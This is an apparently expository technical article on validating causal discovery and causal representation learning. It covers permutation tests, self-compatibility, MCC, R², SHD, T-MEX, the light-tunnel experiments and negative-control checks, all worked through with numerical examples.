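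Grünbaum and colleagues could not explain why the mean error fell roughly linearly as the hit rate rose. The trend may arise because they drew both the target and the probes at random. If mistakes in the graph make the model wrong about a certain share of the effects, they lower the hit rate and proportionally raise the chance that the target is one of those effects. In real use the probes are not random, since people may know certain effects because they are large or easy to measure. A model could be better at reproducing those effects, so the trend may be weaker.

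The 814 aborted runs, 37% of the total, are another gap. The models that failed to run may have come from unusual graphs, and an analyst with a real dataset would have fixed the problem and carried on. We don't know how often the resulting models would have passed despite being wrong.

The simulation was also easier than real use in two ways. The probes' expected values came from the simulated graph, so they were always right, whereas an expert can get one wrong and make a correct model fail. The dataset also included every variable in the graph, so there were no latent causes.

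Finally, the simulation hardly tested for confounding. In every outlier that Grünbaum and colleagues inspected, either the true or the estimated target effect was exactly zero. They found no outlier in which both the true and the estimated graph had a path from treatment to outcome but the estimate was biased because the model had adjusted for the wrong variables. They attribute this to the small number of variables in the simulation. Analysts with observational data usually have to worry about this kind of bias.

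### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Researchers can also test a causal graph without knowing any effects, because the graph implies that certain variables are independent. Once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable should be independent of every other variable it doesn't influence. For example, if two days have equally wet lawns, the season should not help predict which lawn is more slippery.

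The number of these independences that the data violate is easy to count but hard to interpret. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2025), Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues tested three real datasets for which specialists largely agree on the graph. The data violated 8%, 22% and 50% of the independences implied by the accepted graphs, even though the tests should wrongly reject only 5% of true independences. Independence tests can have much higher error rates than their nominal level, and real systems may have unrecorded common causes.

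Their solution is to compare the graph with shuffled versions of itself:

1. Count the violations of the original graph.
2. Keep the arrows in place, shuffle the variable names among the positions and count again. Repeat this many times (1,000 in most of their experiments).
3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the original. This is the p-value.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that imply exactly the same independences as the original.

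Every shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, so the counts are comparable. If the share in step 4 is above 0.05, the graph's independences are not specific enough for the test to be useful. If that share is small but the p-value is above 0.05, the test falsifies the graph, because the graph fits the data no better than a random relabelling.

The names of the five variables in the lawn example can be shuffled in 120 ways. Only leaving every name in place and swapping "sprinkler" with "rain" give a graph that implies the same independences as the original. If the independence tests make no mistakes and the data contain no other independences, the p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, and the graph passes. But the second analyst's graph, in which the sprinkler causes the season, implies the same independences, so it has the same p-value and the permutation test can never rule it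 out.

In simulations with 10 to 30 variables, the correct graph passed at the 1% level in every setting. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts with incomplete knowledge. On average, the test falsified an expert's graph if the expert knew the arrows among at most 60% of the variables, or if the graph had at least 1.5 errors for every true arrow. On the real datasets, half an error per arrow was enough to falsify a graph.

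A graph can therefore pass with many errors. On data about signalling proteins in human cells, graphs from the search algorithm LiNGAM passed at the 5% level, with an average p-value of 0.036, even though they had slightly more errors than the accepted graph has arrows. Graphs from two other algorithms had even more errors and did not pass. In a further simulation with ten variables, Eulig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the p-value and a measure of how often a graph gives wrong predictions about interventions, so the test does provide some information about effects.

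The permutation test can find mistakes in parts of a graph where nobody knows any effects. In the last two failed runs above, the algorithm missed an arrow, so its graph implied an independence that did not hold. The test could in principle have counted this as a violation. However, the algorithm probably missed the arrow because the 1,000 samples showed little sign of it, and testing the graph on the same samples would be unlikely to reveal more. Eulig and colleagues warn that an inferred graph gains support only from independences the algorithm did not already use. They inferred graphs from half of the data and tested them on the other half.

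### Running the algorithm on fewer variables

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a search algorithm gives contradictory results when run on all the variables and on subsets of them. Leaving a variable out doesn't change how the others affect each other. If the algorithm finds that the sprinkler wets the lawn when the dataset includes rain, but that the wet lawn turns on the sprinkler when the dataset includes the season instead, at least one of these results is wrong.

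The graphs don't have to match exactly, because an omitted variable may have been a link between two others or a common cause of them. Faller and colleagues therefore work out what the full graph implies for each subset. If the full graph contains sprinkler → wet → slippery and the subset omits "wet", the smaller graph should contain sprinkler → slippery. If the subset omits a common cause, the smaller graph should mark its two effects as confounded.

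The paper defines two scores, and lower is better for both. The graphical score is the average number of differences between the graph for a subset of variables and the graph that the full graph implies for that subset. The interventional score is the share of variable pairs for which the graphs disagree about the causal effect or about whether the data can determine it. This score leaves out pairs about which the algorithm makes no testable claim.

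Faller and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an algorithm whose assumptions hold will not contradict itself. A contradiction therefore means either that an assumption is false or that the sample was too small. They still found many contradictions when they ran an algorithm called RCD on 100 simulated datasets that met its assumptions. The interventional score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the full graph, after adjusting for how many arrows the true graph had. When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they chose the one with more errors for 28% of the datasets.

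An algorithm can also be consistent without being informative. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by how unpredictable they are, draws an arrow from each variable to all the later ones and marks every pair as confounded. Its graphs never contradict each other, but they never determine an effect. Conversely, an algorithm can find the correct graph for the full dataset but contradict it on a subset. Self-compatibility tests the algorithm, so it cannot falsify a particular graph, and there is no established score for rejecting an algorithm.

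In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda and Faller (2024) test a causal discovery algorithm by running it once without variable X and once without variable Y. The two resulting models often make it possible to predict Y from X, although neither run used both variables. Schkoda and Faller then compare this prediction with the data. In their simulations, the prediction error was correlated with the accuracy of the causal models.

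These methods and quantitative probing are sensitive to different errors.

| Error | Known effects | Permutation test | Self-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow that leaves the independences unchanged | Can catch it if a known effect depends on the arrow | Cannot catch it | Can catch it if the arrow's direction changes between subsets |
| Missing arrow far from any known effect | Will probably miss it | Can catch it if the data show the dependence | Can catch it if the arrow appears in some subsets |
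| Unrecorded common cause of treatment and outcome | Can catch it if the same cause biases a known effect | Can catch it if it creates a dependence that the graph rules out | Can catch it if it leads to conflicting conclusions |

### Agreement between models and hidden causes

Different algorithms can agree on an effect because they all make the same mistake. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) studied whether fighting other players on the first day of an online role-playing game made people more likely to return the next day. Players who fought were 24 percentage points more likely to return, but they were also more active overall. Three search algorithms, each run with seven settings, produced 21 graphs, all of which led to the same estimate of 17.4 points.

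The estimates matched because all the graphs implied adjusting for the same single variable, whether the player had connected a digital wallet. The graphs treated the number of play sessions and the number of battles against the computer as effects of fighting other players. But the dataset counted only sessions and battles from before a player's first fight with another player, so those fights could not have affected either count. These two zero effects would have made good quantitative probes. When Dang and colleagues also adjusted for both counts, on a subsample with more comparable players, the estimate fell from 13.9 points to 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

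Dang and colleagues then simulated data with a known effect to see how often a wrong estimate passes standard checks that use no domain knowledge. One check replaces the treatment with a randomly shuffled copy, which should have no effect. A second repeats the estimate on random subsets of the data. The third calculates the E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away.

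When the simulation included a hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome, 96.7% of 900 runs passed all the checks, and every one of those estimates was off by more than 5 percentage points. The average error was 13.9 points, larger than the true effect of 10.2 points. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 raised the share that passed from 76% to 98% but left the average error near 14 points. In a scenario where the recorded variables were enough to identify the effect, only 10% of the runs that passed were wrong.

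Shuffling the treatment destroys its link with the hidden cause, and a random part of the data contains the same bias as the whole. A quantitative probe avoids both problems but, like a negative control, can reveal a hidden cause only if that cause also biases the probe. Grünbaum and colleagues' simulation had no hidden causes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often that would happen.

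## Comparing learned variables with known causes

A hidden cause may leave traces in other data. Suppose nobody recorded the season in the lawn example, but a camera photographed the lawn every day. An analyst could train a network on the photographs, treat one of its outputs as a measurement of the season, and adjust for it when estimating the sprinkler's effect. Causal representation learning tries to find such variables without labels. To test a method, researchers run it on data whose true causes they know and compare those causes with the learned variables. This comparison is hard to score because causes that influence one another are correlated, so a variable that tracks one also partly tracks the others.

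### What identifiability promises

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setting. A structural causal model generates the latent causes z, and an unknown mixing function g turns them into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. The analyst sees only x and trains an encoder f to compute learned variables ẑ = f(x), which should correspond to z.

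Without further assumptions, the observations do not determine the causes. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent, with the same distribution. Another model could treat these mixtures as the causes and undo the mixing inside g. Both models generate the same distribution of images, so more data would not distinguish them.

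Methods therefore rely on extra information. Some use experiments that intervene on each cause separately. Others use several kinds of measurement that share some causes, or sequences with a record of which cause an experimenter changed at each step. An identifiability theorem then states how the learned variables can still differ from the true causes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list three standard guarantees, and Li and colleagues add a weaker one for blocks of variables. If the true causes are temperature T and soil moisture M, the guarantees allow the following results.

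| Guarantee | Example of learned variables |
|---|---|
| Up to order and scale | −2M and 3T |
| Up to order and an invertible function of each cause | M³ and e^T |
| Up to an invertible linear map | T + M and T − M |
| As a block | Any invertible function of T and M together, free of all other causes |

How strong a guarantee the analyst needs depends on how the learned variable is used. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that even an unknown scale can distort the estimated effect when the learned variables stand for the treatment and the outcome. For example, if the learned treatment is twice the true treatment and the learned outcome is three times the true outcome, the estimated effect is 1.5 times the true effect.

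For a confounder z, the learned variable ẑ can be any invertible function of z, because holding ẑ fixed also holds z fixed. Several confounders can remain mixed together if the mixture is invertible. But this result applies to the general adjustment formula, which allows the outcome to depend on the confounder in any way. Yao and colleagues extend it to adjustment by linear regression, where it fails if the learned variable is a nonlinear function of the confounder. Suppose a confounder c has a standard normal distribution, the treatment is c plus noise, and the outcome is c plus the treatment plus noise, with all noise variances equal to 1. If the learned variable is c³, a linear regression on the treatment and c³ estimates the treatment effect as 1.29, when the true effect is 1. A more flexible regression could recover c from c³ and remove the bias.

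### R², mean correlation and Hamming distance

To calculate R², the researcher trains a regressor to predict a true cause from the learned variables and scores it on new data. The regressor can be linear or nonlinear, and can use one learned variable or all of them. These choices change what the score means.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares variables one by one. For d causes and d learned variables, it is

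```
MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σ |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|
```

Suppose the first learned variable has a correlation of 0.2 with temperature and −0.9 with moisture, and the second has 0.8 with temperature and 0.3 with moisture. The average absolute correlation is 0.25 if they are paired in the given order and 0.85 if they are swapped, so the MCC is 0.85. The order, sign and scale of the learned variables don't affect the MCC, because it uses the best pairing and absolute values, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the theorem guarantees recovery of each cause only up to an invertible function, researchers replace the ordinary correlation with Spearman's, which compares only ranks.

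The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that appear in only one of two graphs, so lower is better. A reversed arrow counts as two errors under some conventions and one under others. An empty graph has an SHD equal to the number of true arrows, which can be hard to beat. *CausalArena* (2026) ran search algorithms on the recorded variables of the light tunnel, an optical apparatus described below. One method found no correct arrows and had an SHD of 57. Another, GIES, found 72% of the true arrows but added so many false ones that its SHD was 71.

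The choice of score should match what the theory guarantees. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses the MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual causes, and R² where it guarantees only recovery of the space they span. The two scores can differ greatly for the same model. Li and colleagues trained models on *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a set of realistic simulated images and videos built to provide the known causes that scoring these methods requires. On videos of a robot with 57 latent variables, a standard method had an R² of 0.82 and an MCC of 0.25. The learned variables together held most of the information about the causes, but few of them closely matched a single cause. Switching to a contrastive training task, in which the model picks the correct future frame from several candidates, raised the scores only to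 0.92 and 0.36.

### The scores in a study of single cells

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers use these scores and how easily readers can misread them. It introduces CITE-VAE, a model meant to predict how gene expression in cells changes when an experimenter switches off a gene. The model assumes that each cell has unobserved internal programs that change over time and determine which genes are active. It divides the learned variables into a block that responds to the intervention and a block that does not.

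The theorem identifies the responsive variables up to order and scale, and the others up to an invertible linear map. Among other assumptions, it requires a reference condition and at least two distinct interventions per responsive variable. The cell data cover 23 genes, and each test leaves one out, so 22 interventions remain for training. The theorem could therefore cover at most 11 responsive variables.

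Nobody knows the true internal programs of a cell, so Jiang and colleagues used simulated images to test how well the learned variables recover known factors. Each image shows an object whose position, rotation, colour, lighting and shape vary in 11 dimensions, and these factors influence one another from one image to the next. A small neural network predicted the true factors from the learned variables, with an R² of 0.959 for the responsive block and 0.998 for the other block.

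These scores support a claim weaker than the theorem. If CITE-VAE had mixed all the responsive factors invertibly, the small network could have learned to undo the mixing and scored just as well. The Spearman correlations that Jiang and colleagues report (0.997 and 0.988) have the same limitation, because they compare the true factors with the network's predictions. An MCC calculated directly from the learned variables would have tested recovery up to order and scale.

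For the 25,293 real cells, R² instead measures how well the model predicts average gene expression. CITE-VAE scored above 0.95, but so did a penalised linear regression with no latent causes. The correlation between predicted and observed changes from untreated cells is a more demanding measure. CITE-VAE reached 0.691, and the best competing method reached 0.621. These results are evidence that the model predicts well, but only indirect evidence that the learned variables correspond to real programs in the cell.

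### Why correlated causes inflate the scores

Suppose one cause influences another, so that Z₂ = Z₁ + e, where Z₁ has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.25. A learned variable that is a perfect copy of Z₁ has an R² of 1 for Z₁. For Z₂ its R² is

1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

The copy contains no information about e, the only part of Z₂ that does not come from Z₁. Yet a researcher who saw the R² of 0.8 might conclude that the method had also recovered Z₂, or that it had failed to separate the two causes. Yao and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that R² measures how predictable a cause is and does not show whether the method identified it.

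Joshi and colleagues, in contrast, describe R² as robust to correlation, but they use the score differently from Yao and colleagues. They predict each cause from all the learned variables together to see whether the information is present up to a linear map, and correlation does not distort that result. Yao and colleagues predict a cause from a single learned variable to see whether that variable measures only that cause.

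Correlation also hides mixing from the MCC. Let Z₂ and Z₃ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose the learned variables are Z₂ + 0.5 Z₃ and 0.5 Z₂ + Z₃. For a general mixing weight b, the correlation between a mixture and its main cause is

```
corr(Z₂ + b Z₃, Z₂) = (1 + bρ) / √(1 + 2bρ + b²)
```

With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 1.45/√2.15 = 0.989. By symmetry, the other pair has the same correlation, so the MCC is about 0.99 even though each learned variable is heavily mixed.

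| Correlation between the causes | MCC of the mixtures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

By the formula, the correlation equals 1 only if b is 0, in which case there is no mixing, or if the causes are perfectly correlated, in which case no score could separate them. Yao and colleagues' statement that the MCC of such mixtures is 1 is therefore true only in the limit. Joshi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own closed-form analysis, and in their simulations the MCC of a mixed representation rose as high as 0.97. In practice, an MCC of 0.89, as in the first row of the table, can be mistaken for success when it comes from substantial mixing of completely independent causes.

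A learned graph can be correct even when the learned variables mix the true ones. In 100 simulations, Yao and colleagues mixed Z₂ into the learned variable for Z₁ and ran the search algorithm LiNGAM on the results. In 77 of them, LiNGAM found exactly the right graph, giving a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 0. The example is extreme, because they made the noise so small that Z₂ was almost proportional to Z₁, and mixing two nearly proportional variables changes little. But it shows that the SHD of a learned graph means little until another score has established what its variables measure.

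Where researchers control the causes, they can test on data in which the causes are independent. Mueller and colleagues did this for language model features. For each concept, they chose the feature that correlated best with it in the training data, then calculated the MCC on test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. For the mixtures above, this would lower the MCC from 0.989 to 0.894, which only partly exposes the mixing.

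Choosing the features on separate data also keeps chance correlations from inflating the score. When there are many more learned variables than causes, some variables will correlate with any given cause by chance. Joshi and colleagues find that the MCC of random numbers grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m learned variables and n examples. With 16,384 features, a common size for a sparse autoencoder, the MCC is about 0.14 for 1,000 examples and 0.44 for 100.

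### T-MEX: testing for dependence on the wrong causes

Yao and colleagues propose a score that takes the correlation between causes into account. They treat each learned variable as a measuring instrument and require the researcher to state beforehand which causes it should measure. For every learned variable ẑⱼ and every cause Zᵢ, they then test the hypothesis

```
ẑ_j is independent of Z_i, given all the other causes
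```

A perfect copy of Z₁ passes this test for Z₂, because once we know Z₁, the copy adds no information about Z₂. The mixture Z₂ + 0.5 Z₃ fails it for Z₃, because among cases with the same Z₂, the mixture still rises with Z₃. Both results hold however strongly the causes are correlated, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

The score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), is a count of mismatches:

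1. Make a table V with a 1 wherever a learned variable should depend on a cause and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Run all the tests at significance level α. Make a table W with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Count the cells in which V and W differ.

Zero is the best possible score, but statistical tests make mistakes, so even perfect recovery will not always achieve it. If each test wrongly rejects independence with probability at most α and detects a real dependence with probability at least β, then under perfect recovery

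```
expected T-MEX ≤ α × (number of 0s in V) + (1 − β) × (number of 1s in V)
```

With five causes, five learned variables, α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the bound is 0.05 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A score of 1 is below this bound, so it would be no reason for concern. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing when all the tests use the same sample.

### A simulation with a biased effect

To find out whether T-MEX predicts errors in a causal analysis, Yao and colleagues simulated five variables, each with independent noise of variance 1:

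```
Z1 = noise1                  (latent confounder)
Z4 = Z1 + noise4             (treatment, recorded)
Z5 = Z1 + Z4 + noise5        (outcome, recorded)
Z2 = Z1 + Z5 + noise2        (latent)
Z3 = Z1 + Z2 + noise3        (latent)
```

The true effect of the treatment on the outcome is 1. A regression that does not adjust for Z₁ gives 1.5. The encoders received only nonlinear mixtures of the three latent variables and had to produce one learned variable that measured Z₁ alone. Model A was trained for 50,001 steps and model B for 51. Model C was a copy of A corrupted by adding 0.2 Z₂ − 0.1 Z₃ to its output. The scores are averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations.

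| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C, corrupted | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

Model A's T-MEX is close to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, the bound for perfect recovery with perfectly powerful tests. By the equations above, even an exact copy of Z₁ would have an R² of 0.75 for Z₂ and 0.80 for Z₃, so Model A's high R² values for the wrong causes are not in themselves a sign of poor recovery. Anyone who reports such values should first calculate the R² values that an exact copy would have.

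Yao and colleagues mixed the wrong causes into model C, and T-MEX found both unwanted dependencies in all 50 datasets. Judged by R² alone, C might seem to separate the causes better than model A, because its R² is 0.94 for the right cause and lower than A's for the wrong causes.

We can calculate the bias in the estimated effect from the equations. Model A's output behaves like −Z₁, because the equations with that sign reproduce the R² values for model C to within 0.002. Adjusting for model C's variable then gives an effect of 1.22 instead of 1. Imprecise measurement alone would cause a smaller error. If we adjust instead for Z₁ plus independent noise of variance 0.0625, the R² for Z₁ is again 0.94, but the estimated effect is 1.06. Model C does worse because Z₂ and Z₃ are effects of the outcome, and adjusting for an effect of the outcome introduces its own bias.

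T-MEX detects contamination by wrong causes but not imprecision, as the noisy copy of Z₁ shows. This copy depends on no wrong cause, so its expected T-MEX is as good as that of an exact copy, yet the estimate is still off by 0.06. It therefore makes sense to report R² for the intended cause alongside T-MEX.

Yao and colleagues found that T-MEX tracked the bias across the three models and was also associated with bias in an experiment with videos of ants. But their theorem covers only perfect recovery, so it doesn't guarantee that a bad representation will score badly. With a small sample, or with causes so strongly correlated that little variation remains in each one once the others are fixed, the tests may miss the contamination and the score will look good. With a very large sample, they may reject independence because of contamination too slight to affect the estimate.

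The tests also fail when some causes exactly determine another. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which the voltage is the current times the resistance. Given the current and the resistance, the voltage cannot vary, so no test could show that a perfect copy of the voltage depends on it. T-MEX would count this as a mismatch. Yao and colleagues' definitions exclude such cases, but physical systems contain many of them.

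The main restriction on T-MEX is that it requires samples of the true causes alongside the learned variables. Researchers can calculate it for simulations and for real datasets with some labelled examples, but not for causes that nobody has recorded.

### The light tunnel

Most tests of causal representation learning use simulated data that satisfy the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three methods on a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with known causes. The tunnel is a long box with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarisers in the middle, and a camera at the other. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. The methods receive only the photographs and sensor readings and have to recover the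 inputs.

Brightness in the photograph rises roughly in proportion to the lamp setting until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so the overall brightness reveals only the angle between them. Reflections from their frames form a faint ring at the edge of the picture, and this ring shows the individual angles.

Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 labelled examples to check that the photographs contain enough information. It predicted the inputs of 500 new photographs with an R² of 0.976. On the dataset made for CITRIS, one of the three methods, the R² was 0.914. They warn against comparing these figures with the results of methods that learn without such labels. The figures show only that missing information does not explain a method's failure.

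A simulator also produces noise-free photographs and sensor readings from the same inputs. If a method works on the simulated data but not the real data, the difference must lie in how the real system turns inputs into observations.

The contrastive method compares ordinary data with data from interventions on each input. It received 60,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of six conditions. The inputs followed a linear causal model with normally distributed noise, as the method assumes.

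| Data | MCC | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

Gamella and colleagues keep as many arrows in the estimated graph as there are in the true one, so every misplaced arrow adds 2 to the SHD. On simulated data, the method had an SHD of 2, meaning it got one arrow wrong. On real data, it produced very different graphs in each of its five runs, and none of 54 combinations of settings brought the average SHD below 6. The theory assumes that the same inputs always produce the same photograph, but real photographs contain noise from the lamp and the camera. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to this noise. The simulator also smooths out some detail in the reflections, so noise isn't the only difference between the simulated and real data.

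Even the MCC of 0.891 warrants caution because, as calculated above, mixtures of one cause with half as much of a second, independent cause have an MCC of 0.894.

The multiview method takes two kinds of measurement and should recover the causes they share, as a block, while discarding the rest. Gamella and colleagues paired the photographs with three sets of sensor readings. The table gives R² for each input, averaged over three runs from their search over settings, with the shared inputs in bold.

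| Photographs paired with | Red | Green | Blue | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and current sensors | **0.809** | **0.705** | **0.882** | 0.322 | 0.643 |
| First angle sensor | 0.229 | 0.156 | 0.127 | **0.383** | 0.105 |
| Second angle sensor | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.064 | **0.378** |

With the light and current sensors, the method recovered the three colours fairly well. The R² for θ₂ was nearly as high as for green, although neither sensor responds to the polarisers. The method may have failed to discard θ₂. The score could also result from correlation, because the inputs influence one another and a variable that tracks the colours will partly predict θ₂. R² cannot distinguish these explanations, but T-MEX could, since the true inputs are known.

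The method failed with the angle sensors, although this task looks easier. Each sensor reading is almost exactly a linear function of the angle, and the encoder for the sensors learned this relationship. The encoder for the photographs did not learn the angles, even though the same network recovered them with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels. The method did equally badly on simulated data, so camera noise does not explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues speculate that the angles are too subtly encoded in the photographs for the network to find without labels.

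An erratum was published later, after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-developer of the multiview method, and colleagues. The method assumes that different inputs always produce different observations. The erratum clarifies that this is true for the photographs, but not entirely for the light and current sensors. The method therefore succeeded on the one pair that violates its assumptions. The erratum also corrects a statement about R². The revised paper explains that the inputs the method should discard would score near zero only if all the inputs were independent, which they were not.

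CITRIS learns from sequences in which each step is labelled with the input the experimenter changed, and it assigns a group of learned variables to each input. Gamella and colleagues trained it on 80,000 steps and scored it on 1,000 new examples with independent inputs, which removes the problem of correlation between inputs.

| Score | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Average R² for the intended input | 0.092 | 0.120 |
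| Highest R² for any other input | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| Average Spearman correlation for the intended input | 0.230 | 0.245 |
| Highest Spearman correlation for any other input | 0.801 | 0.809 |

A perfect result would be 1 in the first and third rows and 0 in the others. CITRIS encoded at least one of the inputs, but in the wrong group. Because the real and simulated results are almost the same, we cannot tell from them whether the assumptions were wrong or the training went badly. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the original experiments for all three methods and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, which makes a simple programming error less likely.

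A failure on the tunnel is more informative than a success. Gamella and colleagues argue that a method meant for many kinds of real data should be able to handle a system this simple, while a method that passes may still fail on a more complicated one. The experiment also can't show whether a method's assumptions about causes hold in nature, because a computer chose the inputs according to an artificial causal model. It tests only whether the method works with real cameras and sensors.

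Later studies have used the tunnel for purposes other than recovering the inputs. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict the reading of one light sensor after an intervention on the red light, with both polarisers hidden. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the tunnel to test whether classifiers remain accurate when conditions change. The 2025 scores for recovering the inputs still appear to be the most recent.

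## Using known effects to test an inferred latent cause

Most of the scores above compare learned variables with recorded values of the true causes. Analysts usually lack these values, which is why they have to infer the cause. But they may still know some effects that a correct model should reproduce. For example, sprinklers do not cause rain. If the sprinkler still appears to affect rain after the analyst adjusts for a learned "season" variable, that variable has probably missed some of the confounding.

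This check extends quantitative probing beyond its published scope, which covers only effects between recorded variables. It combines known effects with negative controls in five steps:

1. Write down the known effects, their expected values and the tolerances before fitting anything.
2. Infer the latent cause from data that exclude the outcomes of at least some of these known effects.
3. Estimate each known effect without adjustment, to see whether there is any bias to remove.
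4. Estimate it again, adjusting for the learned variable, and compare the result with the expected value.
5. Estimate the target effect with the same adjustment.

### Which known effects can serve

The data alone do not fix the scale or sign of a latent cause. Suppose temperature is latent and influences four recorded variables, each equal to bᵢ × temperature plus independent noise. The covariance of any two is then bᵢ × bⱼ × the variance of temperature. If we replace temperature with −2 × temperature and every bᵢ with −bᵢ/2, all the covariances stay the same. An analyst who knows that one degree of warming raises the first variable by 3 might therefore find an effect of −1.5, even if the learned variable captures temperature correctly.

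Yao and colleagues call a learned variable causally valid for a particular estimate if using it in place of the true cause leaves that estimate unchanged. A variable may be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Temperature on an unknown scale can serve as a confounder to adjust for, but not as a treatment whose effect per degree we want to know. It can also serve as an instrument, which is a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment and is independent of the hidden confounders. If the outcome changes by β for each unit of treatment, an instrument I gives

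β = cov(outcome, I) / cov(treatment, I).

Replacing I with an invertible function of I changes both covariances by the same factor, so β stays the same. Mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, also stays the same.

The same reasoning determines which known effects can test a learned variable.

| Known effect | What the analyst must fix first |
|---|---|
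| Size of the latent cause's effect on a recorded variable | Scale and sign |
| Sign of that effect | Sign |
| Ratio of the latent cause's effects on two recorded variables | Nothing, if the learned variable is a linear function of the cause |
| Absence of an effect of the latent cause on a recorded variable | Nothing |
| Effect of one recorded variable on another, adjusted for the learned variable | Nothing, if the adjustment is flexible enough |

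A few recorded values of the cause, such as a week of thermometer readings, can fix the learned variable's scale and sign. One of the known effects can also do this, but it then no longer counts as a test. Suppose a degree of warming is known to raise one variable by 3 and another by 6, and the learned variable has effects of −1.5 and −3. Dividing the learned variable by −2 makes the first effect correct by construction, but the second effect then also matches, and that is evidence. An analyst who knows five effects of a latent cause can therefore use at most four to test effect size, and should calculate the hit rate from those four. If the learned variable is a curved function of the cause, one known effect is not enough to fix the scale.

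Effects between recorded variables avoid this problem, but the result still depends on the form of the adjustment. A linear regression can leave bias even when the learned variable is an invertible function of the confounder, as in the earlier example with c³. Before rejecting a learned variable because of a missed probe, the analyst should repeat the adjustment with a flexible curve or within narrow bands of the learned variable.

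### A worked example with a negative control

Let Z be a latent confounder, T the treatment, Y the outcome of interest and N a negative control. Z and all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1.

```
T = Z + noise
Y = 0.5 T + Z + noise
N = Z + noise
```

The target effect of T on Y is 0.5, and domain knowledge says that T has no effect on N. We regress Y and N on T, adjusting for learned variables of different quality. Each learned variable is Z plus independent noise.

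| Adjusting for | Apparent effect on N (true value 0) | Apparent effect on Y (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A copy of Z with R² = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| A copy of Z with R² = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| A copy of Z with R² = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Z itself | 0 | 0.50 |

For a copy with R² = r, the remaining bias is (1 − r)/(2 − r). An R² of 0.8 leaves a third of the original bias, even though it might look like a success. Calculating that R² requires recorded values of Z, but the analyst can see the apparent effect of 0.17 on N without them.

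The tolerance sets how much of this bias the analyst accepts. With a tolerance of 0.1, as in Grünbaum and colleagues' simulation, any copy with an R² above about 0.89 passes, so the estimate of the target effect can be up to 20% too high. The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 observations, a standard test at the 5% level has only about a 40% chance of detecting the 0.17. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 275 observations.

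In this example, the two biases are equal only because Z affects N and Y equally. If we change the last equation to N = 0.2 Z + noise, adjusting for the copy with R² = 0.8 leaves an apparent effect of 0.03 on N, while the estimate for Y is still 0.17 too high. If N does not depend on Z at all, the apparent effect on N is zero whatever we adjust for, even a column of random numbers, so the control always passes and tests nothing. Step 3 of the procedure detects this, because the control shows no bias before adjustment either.

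A control can also fail when the learned variable captures Z perfectly. Suppose a second latent variable V influences T and N but has no direct effect on Y, so that T = Z + V + noise and N = V + noise. Adjusting for Z gives the correct target effect of 0.5, but T still appears to change N by 0.5. A failed control is therefore a reason to look for another shared cause of T and N before discarding the learned variable.

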